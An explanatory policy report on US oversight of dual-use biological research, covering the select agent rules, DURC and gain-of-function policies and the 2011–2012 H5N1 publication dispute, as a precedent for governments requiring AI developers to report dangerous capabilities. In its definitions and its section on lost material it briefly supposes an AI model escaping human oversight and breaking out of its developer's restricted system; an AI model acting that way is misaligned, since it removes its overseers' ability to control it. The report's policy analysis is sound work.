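# Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research as a Precedent for Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities

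## What dual-use research oversight is and why it is compared with AI reporting

Dual-use research is scientific work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. The term is most common in the life sciences, where methods that help a laboratory develop a vaccine can also help a hostile group make a pathogen more dangerous. Since 1996 the United States has built up oversight of such work through laws on who may hold the most dangerous organisms, conditions on federal research money, and committees that review experiments before they begin. Much of this oversight depends on requiring scientists and institutions to tell someone in authority about a risky plan, a worrying result or a missing vial.

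Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. A company testing a new model may learn that it can help a user plan a cyberattack or grow a pathogen, when few people outside the company know this. A government that wants early notice of such findings must decide what companies have to report, when, and to whom. American biologists and officials have been working on the same questions for three decades.

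### Basic terms

The US government first defined dual-use research broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the 2004 charter of the government's main advisory board on the subject described biological research with a "legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. Much ordinary biology fits that description, so later policy singled out a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) reproduces the official definition, which covers work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An example would be an experiment that made the anthrax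 bacterium resistant to a standard antibiotic.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of it is harmless, such as giving bacteria the human insulin gene so that they make insulin for people with diabetes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the phrase became common in public debate in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 bird flu, and US policy has since used it only for studies of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. People still confuse the two meanings. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) calls the term a catchall that has confused the public and sharpened political division.

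A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list that only registered institutions and vetted people may hold. Examples include the smallpox virus and the plant toxin ricin. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, the list currently has 63 agents and toxins, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024. These rules apply to the material itself, however a laboratory uses it, whereas the DURC policies apply to the experiment.

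A dangerous AI capability is a model's ability to do something that could substantially help someone cause large-scale harm or let the model escape human oversight. Coaching a person with no laboratory training through the production of a toxin would count. A capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do a specified dangerous task. Testers might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, set both the same problem, and compare the results. A capability report is a notice to a government that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability.

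### How the concern arose

Federal control of dangerous organisms grew out of a 1995 case in which the authorities arrested a microbiologist who had misrepresented the reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded the next year with a law that required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories.

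The subject became far more urgent in October 2001, when someone sent four letters laced with anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* page puts the cost of cleaning the contaminated offices at more than $23 million. Government statements suggested that the sender was a US-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* recounts, this raised doubts about whether scientists could be trusted and whether their stocks were secure. Congress tightened the rules on possessing dangerous biological agents in 2001 and 2002.

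Locks and background checks could do little about a second worry, the risk from published papers. Australian researchers were trying to control wild mice with a virus that would make them infertile. They used mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not endanger humans, and added a gene for a protein that regulates the immune system, hoping to strengthen the contraceptive effect. The altered virus proved far more lethal, killing 60 percent of infected mice even in a genetically resistant strain. It also killed mice that vaccination had fully protected against the original virus. Critics feared that the paper would show terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

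The fullest early account of the case is in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The researchers asked colleagues whether they should publish, then submitted the paper to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. The journal printed it in February 2001. The Council's committee thought publication was right. Earlier papers had already described the technique, and specialists could have predicted that such a gene might make the virus more virulent. Publication also alerted other scientists, who could start looking for treatments and would know what to test for in an attack. That defence is reasonable, but it was made in hindsight, after a review in which neither the reviewers nor the editors raised any concern about misuse.

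The other paper that drew wide attention came from Eckard Wimmer's laboratory, which had assembled infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised pieces of DNA. News reports presented this as proof that anyone could build a virus from mail-order chemicals. In the House of Representatives, Dave Weldon introduced a resolution criticising the publication, but the resolution did not pass. The National Research Council was less alarmed, because virologists had known since 1981 that DNA copies of the poliovirus genome could produce live virus, and Wimmer's method was laborious and offered a terrorist no technical advantage. Lawmakers and specialists came to opposite views of the paper's danger, and there was no agreed procedure for settling the matter.

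### The Fink report and the NSABB

The Council's report is usually called the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist who led the committee behind it. The committee met from April 2002 to January 2003 and distinguished two dangers: that someone might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, and that research results or techniques might help someone create a new one. Recent laws dealt with theft. For the misuse of knowledge, the committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's risks against its benefits before the work began.

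It proposed that reviewers look at seven classes of "experiments of concern", those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection;
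- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Researchers would state on an existing form whether their project fell into one of the seven classes. Their institution's biosafety committee would then clear the project, reject it or, in difficult cases, refer it to an expert committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and possibly to the NIH director. The Fink committee wanted projects reviewed early because much of a manuscript's content may already have spread through informal contacts and conference presentations by the time it reaches a journal. For publication, the National Research Council preferred voluntary review by scientists and journals. It feared that vague government categories of sensitive information would drive researchers away from biodefence, and judged that risk greater than the risk of an occasional harmful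 paper.

The committee also asked for a standing board where scientists and security officials could work together. On March 4, 2004, HHS announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), managed by NIH, to advise every federal department that conducts or supports relevant research (HHS 2004). As CIDRAP's *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research* noted, the board differed somewhat from the one the Fink committee had recommended, though it had the same goals. The NSABB cannot license or forbid experiments, and the departments decide whether to act on its recommendations.

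### The US rules in order

The rules that followed differ in legal force. Select agent rules are law and bind anyone who holds a listed organism. The research policies are mainly conditions of federal funding, so they may not reach privately funded work. The latest is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Date | Rule | Main effect | Source |
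|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, section 511 | Created the select agent list and controls on transfers | Federal Select Agent Program |
| 2002 | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act | Extended control to possession and use | Federal Select Agent Program |
| March 29, 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Began regular agency review of funded work with 15 agents and toxins | HHS |
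| September 24, 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Gave research institutions a formal part in finding and managing DURC | HHS |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for certain gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Congressional Research Service |
| 2017 | Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) | Replaced the pause with review before funding | Congressional Research Service |
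| May 2024 | Combined policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens | Joined the two systems, with effect from May 6, 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
| May 5, 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy | Congressional Research Service |
| July 20, 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bars federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research; replaces the research policies of 2012 to 2024; leaves select agent rules in force | U.S. Government |

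The 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Gillum and colleagues write that the order rescinded that policy, while the Congressional Research Service says it called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The Service also says it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement was more than ten months late. The administration released it to the public on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function work stays in place until they have done so and set up the new reviews.

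### Planned work, unexpected results and lost material

Biological oversight asks people to report three quite different things, and each has a counterpart in AI.

Some reports cover planned work. Under the 2026 policy, scientists who apply for federal money must first decide whether their project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and sign a statement of their conclusion, called an attestation. The government can then refuse the money or ask for changes before anything dangerous exists, but it has to rely on a forecast from the person who wants to do the work. The AI counterpart is a notice that a developer plans a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

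If funded work unexpectedly turns out, at any point, to be something that may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the 2026 policy requires the lead scientist to stop at once and notify the funding agency, the institution's review committee and its contact officer within 24 hours. Such a report comes too late to prevent the discovery, but officials can still limit who learns the details and begin work on a defence. The AI equivalent is a capability that a developer finds in a model it has already trained, perhaps without anyone having looked for it.

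The mousepox experiment shows why a system needs both of these duties. The project's stated aim was pest control, using a virus harmless to people, so a review of aims alone would have approved it. A well-informed reviewer might have recognized the danger of the added gene from earlier papers, but a duty to report unexpected results applies even if no reviewer foresees the danger.

A third kind of report covers lost or escaped material. Institutions registered with the Federal Select Agent Program must promptly report any theft, loss or release of a select agent, including small events such as a needlestick, a spill or a bite from a laboratory animal. The authorities need to know what is missing and who may have been exposed, whether or not the research was wise. For AI, the closest match to a stolen vial is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone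 with a copy can run it. The match for a leak is a model that breaks containment by getting out of the restricted computer system where its developer was running or testing it.

### The case for the comparison

American biosecurity policy already addresses AI in limited ways. A working-group charge on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page calls for the board to propose ways to test AI models' ability and tendency to assist with specific dual-use biology tasks. The 2026 policy does not go as far. Its ban covers purely computational research only if a foreign entity of concern is involved, and it provides for a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Neither document creates a general duty to report AI capabilities, so any lesson for AI has to be drawn by analogy.

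The analogy starts with who learns of a finding first. In the more than six months between the mousepox paper's submission and its publication, only its authors, the colleagues they had consulted, and the journal's editors and reviewers knew of the finding. An AI developer that evaluates a model before release is in much the same position. Both fields rely on the discoverer to report a result because outsiders cannot ask about one they have never heard of.

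The discoverer also bears only a small part of the risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the gain-of-function debate, the public means everyone who could fall ill or die from a pandemic pathogen, whether it spread naturally, by accident or by design. A discovery can bring a laboratory a publication and its next grant, or a company a product. Even a careful laboratory or company may give less weight to the harm strangers could suffer than those strangers would.

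Timing also matters, because vaccines, treatments and software repairs take time to prepare, and a warning is most useful before an attacker has the same information. The Fink committee concluded from this that publishing the mousepox result was valuable because it alerted defenders, a conclusion in tension with secrecy. A confidential report to a government gives defenders more time to prepare only if officials pass the warning on to the people who can build the defence.

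## The H5N1 flu papers of 2011–2012 and the attempt to restrict their publication

In the winter of 2011–2012 the US government tried to restrict the details of a dangerous result to the scientists and health officials who could use them for defence. Two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and both had papers ready to publish. The government gave up within a few months, and journals printed both papers with their methods included.

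### The experiments

H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, as Gottron and Shea (2012) report in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. Nobody knew whether the virus could change so that it spread easily from person to person. The answer would help governments decide whether to spend more on preparing for H5N1 or turn to more pressing threats.

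The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, paid several groups to study H5N1. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked separately, using different methods, and each produced a virus that passed between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as a stand-in for humans, though a virus may behave differently in people. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the animals. Scientists disagreed about how lethal Fouchier's was, and that disagreement later split the NSABB.

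Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He told the audience that someone had talked him into doing something "really, really stupid", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic. He sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one.

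Accounts differ on how the manuscripts reached the NSABB. Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017) says that the editors of *Science* sent Fouchier's paper to NIH, which passed it to the board in October 2011. Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1: A Cautionary Tale* (2014) that someone showed the manuscripts to the White House National Security Staff, who took their concerns to HHS. Both accounts may be true. NIH had paid for the research, but according to Gottron and Shea it did not know that the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted them for publication.

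### The advice to withhold the methods

In a similar case in 2005, the board had supported publication of two papers on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. This time its members unanimously advised that the authors should publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* announced this advice on December 20, 2011. The board also wanted the papers to explain the public health purpose of the research and the safety measures in the laboratories. The government promised to set up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

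Board members explained their reasoning in a statement that *Science* and *Nature* published at the end of January. In the passage that Gottron and Shea quote, they found "significant potential for harm" in full publication and judged that the harm exceeded the benefits. They still wanted the main result made public because it showed that H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic without laboratory involvement.

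HHS could only ask the journals to restrict the papers, because it had no authority over publishers. It had already failed once to sway a journal, over a 2005 paper on botulinum toxin. *Science* and *Nature* agreed to hold the papers while the discussion continued, but *Nature*'s editors stressed that no outside recommendation bound them. They commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication.

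In January 2012 a group of 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in research on modified H5N1 viruses that might spread more easily. Federal agencies that ran or funded such work said they would observe it too. Some experts compared the pause to the one biologists adopted in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules for genetic engineering. The researchers had meant the pause to be short, but it lasted until January 2013, according to van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015). It gave governments time to discuss policy but did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers.

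### The WHO meeting and the board's reversal

In February 2012 WHO convened a small group of public health and influenza experts, most of them flu researchers. They concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks and recommended printing both papers in full, once the authors and journals had prepared the public and dealt with questions about safety and security. Flu researchers knew the science best, but they had a professional interest in keeping their field open. Security specialists had a much smaller part in this meeting than in the NSABB's review.

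The authors presented unpublished data in Geneva and corrected some misunderstandings. Later that month Fouchier said publicly that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, although it killed animals given large doses directly into the lungs (CIDRAP News, *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*). NIH asked both authors to revise their papers and called the NSABB back for a closed meeting on March 29 and 30.

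The board now voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test it applied. The board supports unrestricted publication unless others could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it.

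The majority and the minority disagreed about what the manuscript contained. The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so neither would help anyone do harm in the near future. They added that details that would enable someone to make such a virus should be left out of the paper. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper already included those details. To them, his altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the natural strain, which was known to be highly lethal in humans.

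The majority also had information the board had lacked in the autumn. Members saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that the results might help with monitoring, and they heard a classified security briefing. They worried that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding health information. The board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revised science or the diplomatic concern did more to change the vote.

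### The dissenters' account

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper and then wrote to NIH to complain about the meeting. The letter leaked, and *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarizes it. The article appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes. Osterholm called the agenda "one-sided" and thought NIH had designed it to produce the result that followed. He objected that the experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat were doing similar research themselves, and that no one from the front line of bird flu control testified about whether the data would be useful there. He also thought the security briefing left out the danger that careless scientists might repeat the experiments in poorly protected laboratories.

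Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result, not included in the manuscript, that could raise the same questions. He wrote that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, rejected the charges. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her saying that members had received a draft agenda on March 21 and that NIH could find no comment on it from Osterholm. She also said that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had spoken for disease control, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. Because the briefing was classified, outsiders cannot judge whether it was.

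Ehrlich, who also voted no, describes a conflict of interest that Patterson's reply does not remove. NIH had funded both projects and managed the board that was judging them. The director of the institute that paid for the work took part in the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich argues that an agency that thought research important enough to fund has a stake in seeing it published, though she does not accuse anyone of bad faith. She proposes a presidential commission with its own staff, budget and agenda, in which the funding agency would play only a limited part.

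The government accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value for public health and must reach those able to use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

### The arguments over publication

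Fouchier's main argument for publishing was early warning. If health workers knew which changes in the virus to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in the wild and try to eradicate it at the source. Even if eradication failed, scientists would have gained months to test vaccines and drugs. Kawaoka was more cautious about searching for particular changes and preferred to watch for the traits they produced.

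The critics doubted that anyone could act on such a warning. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, said before the second vote that he was not confident that anyone would spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, and that existing vaccines and drugs were not good enough. Experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told Osterholm that the data would not fundamentally change disease control in affected countries without major new resources. The dissenters added that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that focusing on the laboratory results could then distract from more important changes. These objections weakened the case for an immediate benefit from publication, but they had less force against its longer-term value to research, which did not depend on the monitoring systems of 2012.

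Fouchier and two colleagues argued that the paper did not add to the risk of misuse, because scientists had already published methods for making similar viruses. Enemark answers that a paper also collects, orders and explains scattered information, work that would otherwise take time and skill. But he also cites research finding that the success of weapons programmes depends heavily on organisation and management, which no paper can pass on. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that supports both points. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, but the group never carried out the large-scale release it had planned.

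The debate gradually turned to a separate concern, accidents. Even if a laboratory with good safety equipment could do the experiments without harm, one with poor equipment might repeat them from the published description and let the virus out. Enemark cites an estimate by the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a scientist somewhere catching such a virus approaches 20 percent over ten years. An infected scientist would not necessarily start a pandemic, and Fouchier pointed out that research had never triggered one. But laboratory infections with the SARS virus had gone undetected before.

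Nobody making these arguments could offer a figure that the others would accept. There were no reliable data on the probability of an attack or of a successful early warning, and no common scale for comparing a gain in public health with a loss of security. Even if Fouchier's strain was less dangerous than people had feared, the case for publishing the method was not clearly stronger, because publication would be safer but also less useful.

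### The Dutch export licence

On March 7, 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit before he could send the details of his study outside the European Union (CIDRAP News, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). A 2009 EU regulation controls the export of dual-use goods and technology, and its list includes highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, so emailing the manuscript to *Science* counted as an export. According to Enemark, no European government had required a permit for submitting a scientific paper before.

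Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication altogether, Arms Control Law reports, but export control was the only legal tool they had. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a permit, but he applied under protest after the government warned that he could face up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He received the permit on April 27, after officials had met scientists and security experts in The Hague.

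Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. The regulation exempts "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It ruled that making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also found that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s interest in publishing it as a sign of its novelty. By that reasoning, few papers that a journal wants to publish would qualify for the public-domain exemption, since journals seldom want papers whose contents are already public.

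An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in mid-2015, though accounts disagree on the exact date. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received the permit he asked for and so had suffered no damage. The judges did not decide whether his work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a permit.

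Both sides could therefore claim that the law was still open. The Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated it. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people thought the permit rule still applied, and that a scientist who objected would have to go to court before asking for a permit. He also pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no permit, although readers around the world could have it within minutes.

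The Dutch case is a discouraging precedent for a government that wants to control dangerous knowledge. Unlike American officials, Dutch officials had the power under export rules to refuse publication and punish anyone who published anyway. But the rules offered no way to approve a limited release, so officials could only forbid the export or allow the whole paper out.

### Why the details could not go to a limited group

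The NSABB's first recommendation depended on a system for sharing the withheld methods with selected researchers, but no such system existed. Someone would have had to store the methods, decide who could see them, and keep doing so as new people entered the field. The system would also have needed penalties for passing the details on and a way to send them across borders. The government began work on these questions only after it had announced the plan, and Patterson acknowledged in the April 2012 letter that the discussions had led to the conclusion that no such system could be ready quickly, if at all.

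American law made it hard to withhold details of the research without classifying them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless security requires a restriction, in which case the government should classify them. Export rules also exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers are free to publish it without a security review. The government's request to leave details unpublished put that exemption in doubt. If it no longer applied, even explaining the work to a foreign student in an American laboratory could count as an export.

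The board met this problem itself when it reconvened in March. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that international experts could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued special licences. The experts received paper copies and had to return them. The system was meant to share information with responsible scientists abroad, but the government had difficulty sharing it even with advisers it had invited.

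The Freedom of Information Act was another difficulty, because anyone can request a federal agency's records and the agency can refuse only under one of the act's exemptions. Classified records are exempt, but classified methods would have been of little use to foreign health workers, and the United States could hardly classify research that a Dutch team had done in Rotterdam.

International agreements were another reason to publish the papers in full. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to laboratories elsewhere under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, which promises them a share in the benefits of the research. WHO's experts feared that these countries would send fewer samples if wealthy governments kept some of the results to themselves. The NSABB majority gave this danger considerable attention in March 2012.

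Editors did not want to print a paper without its methods unless other scientists could get them elsewhere. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that many flu researchers needed the details, and that his journal would publish in full by default as long as no other channel existed for sharing them. *Nature* announced that it would not consider removing key details or limiting access in future cases.

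Finally, the information was already partly public, because Fouchier had spoken in Malta about his work before any official reviewed the paper. The Fink committee had earlier warned that results get out this way. Gottron and Shea concluded that a government that decides later to restrict such information may be unable to stop it from spreading. They thought enough federal money might overcome the other obstacles, and noted that the government already vetted people who handled select agents and might build on that system. It had not done so by the time the papers appeared.

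A government that asks AI developers for confidential reports would face similar questions about who may read them. If a company reports that its model can find flaws in widely used software, engineers at other firms and officials in other countries would need the details. An urgent report does not leave enough time to vet them and settle what the law allows them to see.

### Review after the work was done

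The viruses already existed when the NSABB saw the manuscripts. The board's advice on publication could influence how many people learned to make them, but it could not lower the chance of an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin. The board reached this conclusion itself in March 2012, writing that reviewers should identify such research early, well before a manuscript is ready for publication.

It is less certain whether an earlier review would have stopped the work. Ehrlich argues that the research clearly fell within the Fink report's seven classes of experiments from early on, so its funders should have examined the plan and prepared for a surprising result. Van der Bruggen stresses how much review had already taken place. Fouchier had applied for his grant four or five years before the Malta speech and had upgraded his laboratory for the project. He had also sat on the advisory board for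 the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and nobody accused him of breaking a rule.

The two accounts are consistent, because the existing checks dealt mainly with whether the laboratory could handle the virus safely, and nobody had agreed in advance what to do with the knowledge if the experiment worked. Van der Bruggen also says the experiment's success surprised the team. A single review at the funding stage might therefore have underestimated the danger, which is why he wanted the assessment to continue throughout a project.

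US policy moved in that direction. The first DURC policy, issued during the board's March meeting, and the 2014 funding pause both applied to research before it had produced a paper.

A report made shortly before an AI model's release comes at about the same stage as the H5N1 manuscripts. Officials can still ask the company to delay the release or limit access, but the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The H5N1 case suggests that governments and developers should agree before training begins on who will receive the details of a dangerous result.

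### Later proposals for deciding what to disclose

Enemark proposed a way out of the choice the Dutch government had faced. Under a "permit for targeted export", a scientist would give the government a list of people who should receive the full findings, and one permit would cover everyone on it. A letter from a journal editor could confirm that reviewers had found the science sound. The government would pay for the transfer and send the findings, with the list of recipients, to a United Nations office. That office would forward them to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

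This last step is meant to show that the government is not hiding a weapons programme, and it also supports the treaty's commitment to sharing peaceful science. But every member government would receive the method, including any that might misuse it, so the proposal would do more to keep dangerous findings from individuals than from states. Enemark also accepts that a limited release would help a scientist's career less than a paper in *Science*, so researchers would have reason to resist it.

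RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to settle the question within the institution that produces the information. In October 2025 its Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, published a framework for its own biosecurity projects and offered it to others as a model. Atanda and colleagues define an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. They reserve "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health or national security on a broad scale.

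The framework asks for an assessment at three points:

- Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher states whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. If the answer is no, the rest of the form falls away. Most teams should finish in under half an hour.
- Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team answers a longer set of questions about how likely misuse is and how serious its consequences would be.
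- At the end, the team repeats both parts, so that reviewers can compare the answers with the earlier ones and catch hazards that nobody expected.

Scores for likelihood and impact, each on a five-point scale, place the project on a grid with four risk levels: none, some, major and critical. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. Riskier projects may continue while leaving sensitive methods or data out of their publications, and in rare cases the organisation may halt a project. The organisation's leaders make these decisions with the researchers and can consult an independent review body.

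This schedule addresses the worst failure of 2011, since it makes a team think about disclosure before it has a result. It also covers subjects that the lists of dangerous pathogens miss, including the use of AI in biology. The RAND team tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of RAND's own projects, but this was a limited test, and the system has not yet been used on a contested discovery that a journal wants to publish. The scores may look more exact than the judgements behind them, because the probability of misuse is as hard to estimate now as it was for the NSABB.

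The framework relies heavily on self-regulation, which Atanda and colleagues acknowledge can fall short. They cite Ben Snyder and co-authors, who argue that the NSABB was supposed to give scientists technical help with difficult cases but has offered none since the H5N1 controversy, and that the government has rarely consulted it. An institution that decides to withhold a method today must therefore judge the risk largely by itself and find its own way to get the details to people who could use them for defence.

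## What has to be reported: lists, types of experiment and definitions of risk

An institution deciding what to disclose or report first needs a trigger, meaning a test of which work counts. US research policy has used four main triggers since 2012. The earliest began with a short list of organisms, while the latest has no list and depends on a judgement of how much harm the work could do to society.

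### A listed agent and a listed effect

Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), federal agencies looked for projects that met two criteria. The project had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, all already select agents. The list includes the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, and the viruses that cause two livestock diseases. The project also had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven effects.

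Five of the effects largely match classes in the Fink report: greater harm, loss of immunity or vaccine protection, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, and a change in the species or tissues an agent infects. The policy exempted work on immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. It dropped the Fink report's separate class for turning an agent into a weapon and added two effects: making a host population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating a listed agent that had been eradicated or gone extinct.

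A project that passed both tests was DURC only if agencies judged that it also met the full definition. The tests limited how many projects needed that judgement. In September 2014, Amy Patterson of NIH said that the government had recently checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found that a handful met the criteria (Medical Xpress, 2014).

The 2014 policy asked research institutions to review the same range of work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had invited comments on whether to widen that range, and its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) summarizes the replies. Of 18 comments on the question, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven a wider one. Eight warned that expansion would hurt research. One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any project that had one of the seven effects.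 OSTP kept the list because many institutions had never done this kind of review, and excluded weakened strains of the listed agents. It said it would reconsider the scope once the system was running.

The list had obvious gaps. Neither policy would have applied to the mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents, even though the results matched two of the seven effects. The SARS and MERS viruses were not on the list either, although the funding pause of October 2014 covered both.

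### The properties of the resulting pathogen

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), known as the P3CO framework, defined the pathogens of concern by their properties and had no list. It replaced a 2013 framework that covered only H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people, and also likely to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen was one that resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both.

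Pathogens did not count as enhanced if they were found in nature or if scientists had changed them during disease surveillance or vaccine production. The seven effects from 2012 remained only as reasons for reviewers to take extra care. HHS and OSTP could also agree, after consulting other departments, that a particular pathogen no longer needed this review because new information had changed how its risks or benefits were understood.

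A definition of this kind can apply to a newly discovered virus without anyone updating a list. This one also covered a much narrower range of harms than the DURC policies. It excluded diseases of crops and livestock, and antibiotic-resistant anthrax would not meet it because anthrax does not spread readily from person to person.

P3CO also required funding agencies to make a difficult forecast. An agency applying the test to Fouchier's experiment would have had to predict, before the work began, whether the virus would be highly lethal as well as transmissible. In March 2012 the members of the NSABB could not agree on this even though they had the experimental data.

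### The two categories of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) put both approaches into one document. Category 1 succeeded the DURC policies and kept their combination of agent, effect and judgement, but with a much longer list of agents. It covered all select agents, all pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the group below. The number of effects rose to nine, partly because the policy split some of the old ones and added work on toxins. The definition of DURC also widened. Earlier policies had required that others could "directly" misapply the results, with "broad" consequences. The new policy required only that someone could misuse them, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

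Category 2, which replaced P3CO, covered work expected to make a pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, and work with extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogens. A pathogen no longer had to be "highly virulent" to qualify, only likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. Reviewers then judged whether the result might significantly threaten public health, the capacity of health systems or national security.

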